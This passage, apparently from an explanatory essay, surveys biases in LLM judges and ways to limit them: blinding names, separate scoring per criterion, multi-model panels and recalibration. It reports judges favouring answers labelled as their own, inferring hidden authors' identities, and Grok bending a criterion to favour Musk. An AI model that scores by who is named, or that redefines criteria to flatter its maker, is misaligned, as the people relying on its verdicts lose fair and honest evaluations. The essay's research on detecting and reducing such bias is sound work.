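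The amount of bias a test finds can depend heavily on how the test defines bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used an updated measure to recalculate how strongly models favor their own answers. For Llama 3.3 70B on a general-knowledge test, the figure fell from 68.2% to 9.7%.

### Warnings and instructions

Telling the judge about the problem takes almost no effort, but it doesn't seem to help people much. Wetzel, Wilson and Kort found in 1981 that warning people about the halo effect did not protect them from it. That fits with Nisbett and Wilson's study, where students denied being influenced and so could hardly correct for it.

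Instructions to models have a similar record. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models graded answers under explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, spelling or informal language. Both still penalized them, with effects ranging from medium to very large. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several kinds of prompt against stereotypes and found none that worked consistently across models. Lehr and colleagues also found that telling models to be neutral helped little. An instruction could even make a model overcorrect. Yang and colleagues found that one small, now obsolete model classed over 90% of unbiased content as biased, and a judge like that might mark A down just because A's name appeared.

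Asking a model to check its own verdict looks more promising. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compared naming the bias in the prompt beforehand with having the model judge, criticize its verdict for that bias, and judge again. The second procedure was the most accurate for most combinations of model and bias, and it rarely made the verdicts worse. But the user has to know which bias to ask about. If training has changed the model's standards in general, those standards will probably shape its criticism too, so self-criticism seems better suited to a preference triggered by a name than to a general change in how the model judges.

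### Hiding the name

A judge can't favor a menu for being A's if nothing identifies the menu as A's. Howell and colleagues describe a randomized trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. They also point out that reviewers often recognize senior authors anyway.

They then ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a now obsolete model, giving it identical papers with and without invented authors. Adding an author made the model less likely to recommend rejection, by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average rate. Papers scored lower on quality when their authors were from less prestigious universities than when they were from Harvard and Stanford. Popov also found that a person's name tended to earn a higher score than no name. Hiding only A's name could therefore put A at a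 disadvantage, so anyone who hides it should hide everyone else's too.

Blinding works best against a bias that depends entirely on the label. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of constraints for stories. The models gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's, regardless of who had chosen them. The type of question may also matter. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), a pilot with 58 questions, found that revealing which model had written an answer made almost no difference on factual questions but a significant one on geopolitical topics. Similarly, Landy and Sigall found that a writer's photograph mattered more when the essay was bad. The pilot's system also recorded the scores before revealing the names, so nobody could adjust the scores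 afterward.

An author's identity can be hard to hide from a model that has read much of the internet. GPT-4o-mini worked out who really wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers, until the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B only a paper's title and abstract and asked it to pick the author from five researchers in the same field. The model was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Twenty human researchers were right only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the comparison with people is a little hard to interpret.

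It's less clear how often models act on such guesses. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés without names. The models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from languages, hobbies and volunteering, and they favored the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for reasons before the verdict didn't consistently make the models fairer and may have made some less fair. Chen and Xiao's models also identified the applicant's background 76% of the time, even though every résumé listed the same language. But minority applicants' suitability scores differed from Anglo applicants' by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The experiments differed in country, models and cues, any of which might explain the disagreement.

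Removing A's name helps little if the model can still recognize A from other details, such as the names of A's ships in a shipping plan. A famous executive is presumably easier to recognize than an ordinary applicant. If the model can't recognize A, removing the name should stop both spread across qualities and spread by association, provided that the user also removes the names of A's friends and companies. It doesn't help if the model's way of judging has itself changed, because that change can affect even an essay that never had a name on it.

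### One quality at a time

Interviewers can limit the halo effect by scoring each quality separately before they form an overall view. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) describes how Kahneman introduced this method in the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six qualities instead, such as punctuality and sociability, and the average of the six predicted performance better. An intuitive verdict was also useful if it came after the six scores, and combining it with the average worked best.

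The three authors recommend the same procedure for business decisions. A committee chooses the qualities in advance, scores each from its own evidence, and discusses the overall verdict only at the end. One venture capital firm also compares founders on one quality at a time, asking for example whether someone's technical skills are in the same league as those of the six best founders it has met. Members of the firm believe this has improved some investments, but the authors say measuring the effect will take years. The evidence for hiring is much stronger, because dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions.

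Separate scoring also reduces halo in models. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had six inexpensive models score Brazilian student essays on five qualities, either all in one request or each in a separate request. He measured halo as the correlation that remained between scores after accounting for essay quality and judge strictness. Separate requests lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell in five of the six models. As with human raters, a lower correlation doesn't prove that the scores became more accurate.

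*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a related problem in checklists. When Qwen3-32B assessed medical conversations, about 89% of its verdicts on individual items were the same whether it saw the item alone or with the others. But all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Chance variation can't explain this, since repeating the same request gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time.

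*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three newer models on nine sets of human-scored examples, giving them the criteria either one per request or all at once. The models tended to make the same mistakes as one another either way, which is a reason not to expect too much from efforts to detect and limit the spread.

Separating an interviewer's questions can interrupt an impression that builds up during the conversation. But a model's trained preference is already in its weights, so five separate requests that all mention A could produce five inflated scores. Separate scoring should therefore help most when each request leaves out the name and contains only the relevant evidence, such as tasting notes for the cooking score. Requests should also leave out earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a previous score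 in the prompt compromises the independence of the next one. The tool *Autorubric* (2026) makes a separate request for each criterion, shuffles the possible answers and lets the model reply that it can't assess something.

Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for a model to redefine a quality to suit the person it prefers, as Grok did when it gave Musk the edge in "holistic fitness". The model can still apply the criteria unfairly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models favor answers from their own family even when the criteria are fully objective. The user should also fix the rule for combining the scores, such as a simple average. If the model gives the final verdict itself and can see A's name, its preference can affect the result again at that step.

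There is less evidence on whether it helps to have a model compare all the candidates on one quality. Lee's necklace experiment is encouraging because the effect of the formal clothes shrank when Claude Fable 5 saw both photographs together. But when candidates are presented side by side, their order can again affect the model's judgment.

None of these methods deals with a change in the judge model itself. A model that has come to overrate essays in A's style can overrate their grammar, argument and evidence even when each is scored in a separate request.

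### More than one judge

Averaging several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A common formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0, three judges count as three, and with ρ = 1 they count as one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on 400 pairs of answers with known winners.

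| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but no more accurate than the best three. But on a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the full panel did best, with 71% compared with 68% for the best three.

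Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges when they decided how pairs of sentences were related, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. In all three of Kohli's datasets, the best single model roughly matched the panel or beat it, by as much as 6.5 percentage points, but a user has to know which model is best. Sunkavalli found that asking the same model repeatedly made scores more stable but not more accurate, so repetition is no substitute for a panel.

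These correlations concern ordinary mistakes, and a preference for A might be less widely shared. Finke and Casper found that companies' models differ in how gently they treat their own makers, so a preference that came from one company's fine-tuning may be missing from other companies' models. If one judge in three adds 9 points to everything linked to A, the average rises by only 3. A panel can dilute all three kinds of spread this way, including a change in the judge, but it can't remove a preference for A that every model learned from the same websites.

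### Checking the judge itself

The easiest way to notice a change in a model's judgments is to have it score the same set of examples at regular intervals. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average scores within each pair differed by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring 20 essays with both models would usually be enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest required about 100. These shifts may not have come from a preference, so they show only that an outsider can detect a change without knowing its cause.

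If people have also scored the examples, the user can correct the model's scores. Sunkavalli measured each model's average difference from the human scores on 100 essays and subtracted it from the model's scores on other essays, which reduced the typical error on those from 191 to 160 points. This kind of correction removes a shift that affects every essay equally, but it would leave a shift toward essays that sound like A. To detect that shift, the user has to compare essays in A's style with essays in quite different styles, so the fixed set has to include both.
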